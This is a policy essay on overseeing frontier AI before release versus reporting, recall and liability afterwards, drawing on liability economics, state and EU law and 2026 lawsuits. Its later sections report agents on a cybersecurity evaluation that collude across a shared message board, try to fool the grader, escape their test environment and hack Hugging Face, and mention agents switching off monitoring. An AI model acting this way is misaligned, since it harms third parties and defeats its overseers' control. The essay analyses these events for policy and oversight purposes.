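# Overseeing AI development before deployment: how it would work and how it compares with regulation afterwards

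## What overseeing AI before deployment means

Ex-ante oversight of artificial intelligence means checking an AI model before its developer releases it: while the company is planning the model, training it, testing it, or using it for its own work. Ex-post regulation starts later, once the model is out or has done harm, and works through incident reports, recalls, penalties and lawsuits. Medicines and cars give the everyday version of the pair. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it may sell a new drug. A driver needs nobody's approval for a particular journey, but anyone hurt in a crash can sue afterwards. (Drivers also need a licence, and patients do sue drug companies, so most industries live with some of each.)

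Oversight before deployment mostly concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist. Deployment, or release, means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. It follows months of work, and what an outsider could usefully check depends on how far along that work is.

### The life of a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, notes that developers work in stages, though the stages overlap and teams often return to earlier ones. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful running example because its developer, Anthropic, published dates and reasons for many of the steps.

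During planning, the developer decides how much computing power to use, what data to gather and roughly what the model should be good at. It can still change any of this or decide not to go ahead. Hardly anyone outside the organisation knows about the plans, except perhaps a supplier renting out the chips. But the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, expects them to estimate the figure before the main training run starts.

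Training has two phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Post-training then shapes that behaviour through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Before pre-training, a team can filter dangerous material out of the data. Once the run is over, redoing that step properly would mean paying for much of the run again, so developers rely on post-training and on safeguards around the model. Outsiders normally see none of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's test results for Mythos Preview, mentions early indications during training that the model would be very capable, but the public read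 about them in April, when the model was finished.

During post-training, developers typically alternate between training the model and running evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do, until the results satisfy them. They can still change the model's behaviour, add filters that block harmful requests, or delay the release. The only outsiders who know about the model at this point are those the company has given access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to look for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

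Companies often start using a model internally before testing is complete. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because the system is already performing real tasks. An internal system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public product. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the system may be able to edit the company's code or launch training runs. The developer can keep changing the model almost daily, but undoing the model's work is harder, especially if it has helped to build the next model.

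Before letting staff use Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review because it was worried the model might damage its infrastructure. It had not done this for earlier models. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period of internal use usually lasts weeks or months.

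Outsiders have few ways of learning what happens while an AI model is used only inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal products generate none of the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that public ones do. They contrast this with medicines, where the US regulator receives trial plans and results before and during testing, and with nuclear plants, which have inspectors on site. California, New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now all call for reports on the risks of internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what such reports should contain, and proposed that they cover a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards on it and the company's governance. Even with a good report, a regulator still has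 to take the company's word. Kwon and Casper read the two state laws as requiring summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and as giving the regulator no independent way to verify the summaries.

The developer may then offer a limited preview. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, so the company offered it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. During a preview, the developer can still tighten the terms or end a partner's access. Apart from the partners, people outside the company have no first-hand knowledge of the model and rely on what the company publishes.

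A limited preview is already a deployment, since people outside the company are using the model, but people disagree about when deployment begins. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, disputed whether its public deployment could sensibly date from 7 April. Even a model used only internally counts as being on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act.

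Public release gives everyone else access. Anthropic followed the preview with two models in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch, describes one of them, Claude Fable 5, as a version for general use with unusually strict limits on what users can do. How much a developer can change after release depends on how it releases the model. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can add restrictions or withdraw the model. If it publishes open weights, meaning the model's numerical parameters, anyone can download a copy and the developer cannot recall it.

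Models also keep changing after release, and people other than the developer may change them. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) describes a common method: keeping the early layers of the network, which capture general features, and retraining the last few on new data. This costs far less than training from scratch, and the original developer has no control over the result. A regulator may not hear of it either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), had already seen institutions materially change an open model's capabilities with a modest dataset and far less compute than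 that.

### Early does not mean compulsory

Ex-ante oversight is any oversight that takes place before deployment, and it need not involve a government licence. In February 2019 OpenAI built a text generator called GPT-2 and withheld the parameters of the largest version, out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. No law required this, and Varshney and colleagues classed it as self-regulation. They thought it inadequate, partly because a student soon reported having reproduced the model, and partly because researchers competing on the same benchmarks find it hard to stop. Anthropic's refusal to put Mythos Preview on general sale was also voluntary, and Anthropic noted that even its own safety policy did not require it. The EU's notice is also early, but it is compulsory.

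Who does the checking is also a separate question. Government bodies tested Mythos Preview because a private company gave it to them. After release, private parties can do the checking themselves. The crash victim who sues a driver is a private person using public law, and a manufacturer may withdraw a faulty product without waiting for an order.

Ex-ante and ex-post regulation overlap in one case, when a model causes damage while it is still internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that this happened in the 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face. A duty to report such an event applies before release but after harm, so it belongs to both kinds of regulation.

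### The Collingridge dilemma

Over a model's life, the developer mostly has less and less room to change it, while more outsiders learn about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. A technology is easy to steer early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say where to steer it. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

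The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the two halves to different causes, one concerning knowledge and the other control. Little is known at first because many effects appear only when people use a technology at scale and adjust their lives to it. Control is harder by then because businesses and customers have a stake in keeping the technology as it is.

Some technologies have been controlled successfully in the last few decades, so the dilemma cannot be taken literally to mean that all such control is hopeless. The article counts civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power among the successes. Engineers could not foresee every way a disaster could happen, but they could build in layers of protection, and the danger was confined to a limited number of facilities run by competent organisations. Regulators acted on car exhaust only after millions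 of dirty cars were on the road, but the rules could catch up because the pollutants were familiar. According to the article, control is likely to be harder when the risks depend on how people respond to a technology, or when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined.

Frontier AI seems only partly suited to oversight before deployment. A small number of firms build it, which makes its development fairly easy for the law to monitor without a massive expansion of the state, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It resembles nuclear power in that respect, but a reactor has one purpose, while users keep finding new ones for a general-purpose model, so much of the risk is hard to foresee. Testing before release can reveal some of these risks while the model is still easy to change, but it cannot show what millions of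 people will do with it.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also advised keeping several options open, avoiding dependence on a few very large installations, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. He did not rely on better forecasts. A limited preview fits his advice rather well, but publishing the weights of a poorly understood model does not.

Internal deployment makes oversight harder because a company can learn from a model and build on it while outsiders learn nothing. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, objects that a model too poorly controlled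 for the public is even less fit to help build its successor. Patel would forbid companies from using a model this way until the public has had it for at least 90 days, partly so that the public and governments realize what is being built.

The proposal leaves companies time to install safeguards first, but some of the staff behind Mills's report doubt that adequate safeguards exist for the strongest models. If they are right, Patel's rule would in effect stop a company from using such a model to build the next one, which Patel would presumably welcome. Neither position gives a company much reason to think its best model is safe just because it stays internal. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded this to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

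### Who could coordinate it, and what they would need

Governments could use the law to coordinate oversight before deployment, with the power to demand information and punish refusal. Developers could coordinate it together by agreeing to hold themselves to the same checks. Private certifiers, authorised by government but independent of it, could set or check standards for the developers that choose them. Communities could let the people who build, use or live with the models make the rules. Decentralised networks could spread power so that no body can decide, verify or enforce alone.

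Any of them would need five things:

- Coverage, a rule for which models and companies are in. This can fail on a single word. The California and New York laws both reach internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither defines "extensively", one of the terms that trigger the duty.
- Information about which models exist, what they can do and how the company uses them. A federal bill introduced in the US in September 2025 would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.
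- A standard, set beforehand, for how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place this in the planning stage of ordinary risk management, before anyone has analysed the risks. For frontier AI they find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus to build on.
- A decision-maker, who compares the evidence with the standard and says yes, no or not yet. For Mythos Preview that was Anthropic.
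- A way to enforce the decision. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves.

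## Rules before release compared with reporting, recall and liability afterwards

A developer that expects to be held liable for damage its model does has a reason to test the model before release, even if no law requires a test. A government could therefore, in principle, leave testing to developers and make sure that they pay for any harm. Economists studied the choice between requiring precautions and relying on liability before frontier AI existed, usually for factories and hazardous waste, and much of their reasoning applies to AI too.

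### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, whoever causes harm must compensate the victim afterwards, and the prospect of paying makes people careful. Under safety regulation, an authority decides which precautions people must take and enforces them whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell treated both purely as ways of controlling the risk of accidents, leaving aside questions such as what victims deserve. He compared them on four points:

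- **Knowledge of the risk.** Somebody has to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. Liability leaves that judgment to the firm, and regulation gives it to the authority. Firms usually know their own business better. An authority may know more when the research is expensive and no single firm would gain enough from paying for it.
- **Ability to pay.** A firm with $10 million can lose $10 million and no more, however much damage it does. Beyond that point liability gives it no further reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.
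- **The chance of escaping suit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to be worth a lawyer's time. If the harm takes twenty years to appear, the evidence may have gone, and the firm with it. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to come forward.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits are expensive, but society pays for them only when something has gone wrong. Inspectors and paperwork cost money every year, including all the years in which nothing happens.

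Knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, but regulation is useful when firms could not pay for the harm they cause or would not be sued for it. Shavell thought existing law followed this pattern fairly well. If a homeowner's tree falls on a neighbour's car, everyone knows whose tree it was and the homeowner can probably afford the repair, so liability is enough. A plant that leaks a carcinogen is harder to sue, because its victims may fall ill decades later, among many other people with the same disease. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

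### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a developer can run a pre-release check that costs $0.5 billion and lowers the chance of the model causing $100 billion of harm from 1% to 0.2%. That reduction of 0.8 percentage points is worth 0.8% of $100 billion, or $0.8 billion, to society. After paying for the check, society is $0.3 billion better off.

Now suppose the law makes the developer pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was (strict liability). A developer that can pay only $10 billion would save 0.8% of that, or $0.08 billion, by running the check. That is less than the check costs, so the developer skips it. A developer that can pay the full $100 billion would save $0.8 billion, so it runs the check. The break-even point is $62.5 billion, so even a very rich company could lack a financial reason to run the check.

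The chance of escaping liability has the same effect. If the richer developer expects victims to win only half the time, the check saves it $0.4 billion, so it skips the check too. Courts could double the damages when victims win, but that restores the incentive only for a developer that can pay $200 billion.

A regulator could avoid all this by requiring the check. But if the check turns out to cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it is worth $0.1 billion and costs $0.5 billion, so the requirement wastes $0.4 billion on every model it covers. A solvent developer facing certain liability would rightly have skipped the check.

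The regulator needs to know whether the check removes more than half a percentage point of risk. If it thinks the effect is either 0.8 points or 0.1 points, requiring the check would either gain $0.3 billion or lose $0.4 billion, so it should do so only if it is at least 57% confident in the larger figure. Nobody can currently measure the chance of an AI catastrophe this precisely. Even a perfect check would not be worth half a billion dollars if the model had only a 0.1% chance of causing the harm to begin with.

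### Using both

Regulators make mistakes about risk, and liability deters firms less when they might not be sued or couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) accounts for both problems and finds that neither regulation nor liability is necessarily better, and that using them together is generally best.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) by considering uncertainty about the law. Much accident law uses a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The firm has to guess what a court, perhaps years later, will consider reasonable.

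The developer that can pay $100 billion would spend $0.5 billion on the useful version of the check if it knew that a court would find it negligent for skipping it, because skipping would cost it 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, in expected damages. But if it thinks there is only a 40% chance that a court would find it negligent, the expected damages fall to $0.4 billion and it skips the check, even though it can pay the damages and is certain to be sued.

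Uncertainty about what a court will accept can also make a firm too careful. Suppose a second check would cost $0.15 billion but benefit society by only $0.1 billion, by cutting the remaining risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the developer thinks a court would be 90% likely to find one check too few and certain to accept two, the second check would save it $0.18 billion in expected damages, so it would pay for the check mainly to reduce its liability.

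Kolstad and colleagues show that under this sort of uncertainty, negligence liability on its own is inefficient and regulation beforehand can correct it. A comment by Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the argument by adding an assumption it needed, which they describe as mild. On this analysis, when liability is also in force, the regulator should require less precaution than it would if its rule were the only protection. A modest rule makes firms that would otherwise do too little take more care, and the threat of damages still gives a firm a reason to go further when it knows of a danger the regulator missed.

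For AI, this suggests requiring a fairly basic check before release and keeping developers liable for anything it misses. This combination would fail if passing the check also protected developers from lawsuits, because they would then have no financial reason to look for problems the rule didn't name.

### Applying the tests to frontier AI

Developers know more about their models than regulators do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from this point. It describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as trusting companies to design their own precautions while requiring them to disclose evidence that the government can verify. That seems a sensible response, because the regulator gets the developer's information without having to dictate each precaution.

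But a developer that knows its model well can still miss the risks it poses. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By its own account, OpenAI found out days later, when Hugging Face told it. A regulator that collects reports from every developer might also notice patterns that no single company can see, because competitors have little reason to tell each other about embarrassing accidents.

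Whether a developer could pay for a disaster depends largely on how large the disaster is. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The largest developers could probably pay for damage at the bottom of that range, and liability should make them take such accidents seriously. Liability is much less effective against a $100 billion accident, and almost useless against a larger one. It also has little effect on small developers, because a start-up or a hobbyist who retrains an open-weight model may have almost no money to pay damages.

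Insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer with its own money at stake might insist on tests before selling a policy. But insurers can run out of money too, and they would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

The chance of escaping suit seems high, especially for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. A website's owner may notice an intrusion without learning that an agent was responsible, let alone whose agent it was. In November 2026 several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists some of the incidents that had come to light. They include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database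 and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Few victims would sue over a failed break-in or a false tip, even though such incidents may be the best available warning of a serious one.

It is harder to say which approach costs less to administer. A pre-release regulator would have few firms to watch, but it would need staff who understand the models, and any delay to a harmless release would postpone its benefits. Liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs. Lawsuits can then be slow and expensive, particularly when the evidence is on the defendant's computers.

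Taken together, the tests favour liability for frequent, moderate harms that a victim can trace to a product, such as a financial agent that injures its owner's business through an obvious fault. They favour checks beforehand for rare and enormous harms, because the developer could not pay for the damage and often would not expect anyone to prove what happened. They support detailed rules about how to run those checks much less strongly, because the regulator would be guessing about matters the developer understands better.

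### What has to work after release

Regulation after the fact cannot begin until someone notices a problem. During internal deployment, that is almost entirely up to the company, which may itself struggle to spot problems. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

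Someone then has to tell the authorities. The main reporting deadlines are:

| Place | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| EU, code of practice for general-purpose AI | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

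The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines in days.

These deadlines apply only to incidents the developer notices. In California, for example, the 15 days run from discovery. The report can also be very short. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what it must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official could read such a report and still have little idea why the incident happened.

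New York's form has the same four items, and victims cannot sue under the state's act, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The attorney general enforces the act. The state's financial regulator receives the reports and may pass them to the attorney general, and from 2028 it will publish a yearly report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

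The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if it does so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, and state officials said it did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). So SB 53, the country's first frontier AI law, did not require a report of the year's most prominent AI accident, even though it happened in California. The EU code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit for this kind of event.

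OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

A claim for damages also requires proof that the model caused the harm, which can be difficult even when the victim, the model and the developer are all known. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other claims. The state cites the suicide of a 16-year-old after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In both cases a human decision came between the chatbot's words and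 the deaths, so a court has to consider what would have happened without the chatbot, which logs of what it wrote cannot settle.

A victim who proves that a company caused the harm and wins the case may still recover very little if the company is bankrupt.

Finally, someone must be able to take a dangerous model off the market. The AI Act gives the European Commission power to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawing a model from the developer's own servers is technically easy but disrupts customers who have built products around it. For open weights, the order could only stop the developer from distributing more copies. Car owners respond to a recall because they want safe brakes, but someone using a downloaded model for fraud has no similar reason to give it up.

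### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. The case shows that a determined government can act after an incident without a law written for that purpose.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old and very general parts of state law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and its traditional uses include suits over pollution. Neither mentions AI, but Bonta could use them to sue over the hack whether or not SB 53 covered it.

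Bonta argues that the hack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and sometimes behaved deceptively, yet removed safeguards while training and experimenting with them, and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were getting out. Meanwhile, it was assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch. If a court agrees with Bonta, OpenAI would be responsible both for the danger and for misleading people about it.

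These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit's account. A spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned and stronger safeguards in its research systems. The point about other labs may well be true, but it is an awkward defence, because the public has more reason to want protection if the whole industry has trouble controlling its agents.

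Detection was poor in this case, since the victim had to tell the culprit. Reporting was little better. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The office says OpenAI answered mostly with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state therefore filed its case without knowing how many incidents there had been. With a good system of reporting before release, it would already have had at least an outline of them.

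Cause was unusually easy to prove, at least for the main incident, because OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried it out. Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets but did not get into its other customer-facing products. That is a serious breach, but a company of OpenAI's size could easily pay compensation for it.

The possible fines may not trouble OpenAI much either, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, far less than almost any serious safety check would cost. If it instead counted one violation for every customer who had relied on a misleading promise, a million such customers would mean a fine of $2.5 billion for each defendant.

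Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, and Xinhua report that the state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. For future models, the most important request is probably a court order making OpenAI stop the practices and remove the danger. Withdrawing a product would achieve little, because the agents ran on experimental models that the public could not use. The order would have to govern how OpenAI tests its next models, so California is using a lawsuit about past harm to obtain rules that apply before release.

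A court is not well suited to writing such rules. It will hear about one company's mistakes, from two sides with opposite interests, and any order will bind only that company. The advocacy groups' suit would cover five developers, but private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law generally have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do. Either case could take years, and OpenAI will keep building models in the meantime.

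Still, the suit has already produced information, including the figure of more than 80 incidents. A ruling could clarify what courts expect of other developers when they test dangerous agents, which would reduce the uncertainty that worried Kolstad and colleagues. OpenAI's competitors may also improve their test environments before the verdict if they think they might be sued next.

### Product liability in Europe

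The EU is about to make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from AI. Its product liability rules date from 1985, and it was long unclear whether they applied to software. A revised directive from 2024 explicitly covers software and AI systems. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that come onto the market after that date, and the old rules still cover earlier ones.

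A victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court may presume it unless the company proves otherwise. These provisions address the problem that the evidence is on the developer's computers.

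Under the directive, a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. People can also claim for damage to private property and for the loss of personal data. Companies cannot claim, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI. The directive also exempts free software developed outside any commercial activity, which excludes some open-weight models.

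The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with claims that depend on fault, but later withdrew it. The agent incidents of 2026 have revived the subject. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses who should be responsible for harm that happens during testing, before a company has sold anything. Product liability is poorly suited to such cases because it developed around things that people buy. European lawmakers disagree about whether to bring the proposal back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member of the European Parliament compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse for being innovative.

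### Unforeseen harms and irreparable ones

Critics of early rules argue that nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Some capabilities emerge only as developers make models larger, so a rule written last year may burden every developer and still miss the problem that matters. *Trust but Verify* calls this an evidence dilemma, which is much the same as Collingridge's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, recommends starting with compulsory transparency, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

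Liability covers unforeseen harms much better than rules set before release, because the developer pays for whatever harm its model causes, even if the law did not name that harm in advance. Unlike a fixed checklist, liability gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed.

Some harms are beyond compensation, but this common objection does not by itself defeat the case for liability. No payment helps a person who has died, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to order one. In Shavell's analysis, though, damages are meant to make people careful beforehand, and they can do that even if the money never fully compensates the victim. A developer that had to pay the full value of every life lost would have good reason to prevent deaths.

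However, developers would not pay the full value of the harm. Courts tend to award less for a death than the loss is worth, and the largest disasters would exceed anything a company could pay. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when victims are only partly compensated, as with death and serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with safety rules. The paper models victims who can reduce their own exposure to the risk, which is only partly realistic for AI. A hospital can improve its computer security, but disconnecting from the internet would be impractical. Bonta objects even to expecting such precautions, arguing that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from companies' experiments.

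The two arguments are therefore compatible. Some harms can be neither foreseen nor repaired, and checklists and lawsuits do little about these. Precautions that work without anyone predicting the particular harm may help. Hugging Face believes the agents attacked it to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. A regulator would have been unlikely to predict that, but a properly isolated test environment would have stopped the agents whatever their goal, and good monitoring would have limited the damage.

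Few such general precautions exist for a harm like emotional dependence on a chatbot. A model may behave well in every short test and still harm a lonely teenager over months of conversation. Testers can look for warning signs, but they cannot reproduce the effects of those months in a short test, so incident reports and lawsuits will probably remain important here however good the checks before release become.

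## Which gaps earlier oversight is meant to close

Advocates of oversight before release point to five gaps that reporting, recall and liability leave open. A model can do damage before its developer releases it. A company can use a powerful model internally for months while outsiders know almost nothing about it. Some releases are impossible to undo. Outsiders depend on what developers choose to tell them. Models improve faster than legislatures and courts can act. A test shortly before release would help with some of these problems, but others arise much earlier and need checks during development.

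### The July 2026 incident

The hack of Hugging Face is the best evidence that a model can do harm before release. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved third party's systems by themselves from start to finish.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on the work of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

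In early July OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, a model must attack a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without the internet. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

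Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not give access to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. On 8 July, one left a request for help in a shared software store, where other agents could see it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and eventually about 1,200 did. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group.

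The agents soon worked out what the flags were. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and they believed an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how it worked. They found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and got into the company's servers on 11 July. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 already established on the message board. A few refused, but many joined because it might help the others, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

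The agents anticipated a stricter grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents then spent six days working their way into OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests. The next day OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. In this account, OpenAI notified Hugging Face rather than the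 other way round.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the software store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
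- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store offline. The security team fixed the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the agents' messages.
- On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart. The agents had a new message board about a day later.

### What kind of check would have helped

A test just before release would not have prevented any of this, because the research model was not going to be released. The attack also took place during the kind of test that advocates of ex-ante oversight want. OpenAI was measuring what its models could do so that it could choose safeguards for deployment. A law that required more tests of dangerous capabilities, without rules for running them safely, might have made such accidents more common.

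Oversight during development could have required better conditions for the test. OpenAI already had a system that monitored agents' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this estimate may be too favorable because it was made in hindsight. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Testers remove some safeguards on purpose to measure what a model can do, and restoring all of them would spoil the measurement, but testers can keep the monitoring and the isolation.

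It is less clear that an outside overseer would have stepped in. If OpenAI had been required to tell a regulator on 5 July that its agents had taken over and crashed an internal service, the regulator might have asked for the tests to stay off until somebody understood why. But OpenAI's responders knew the systems far better than a regulator would, and they thought they had dealt with the problem. The people leading the response were not aware of the message board or its significance, even though colleagues had seen a message board in May.

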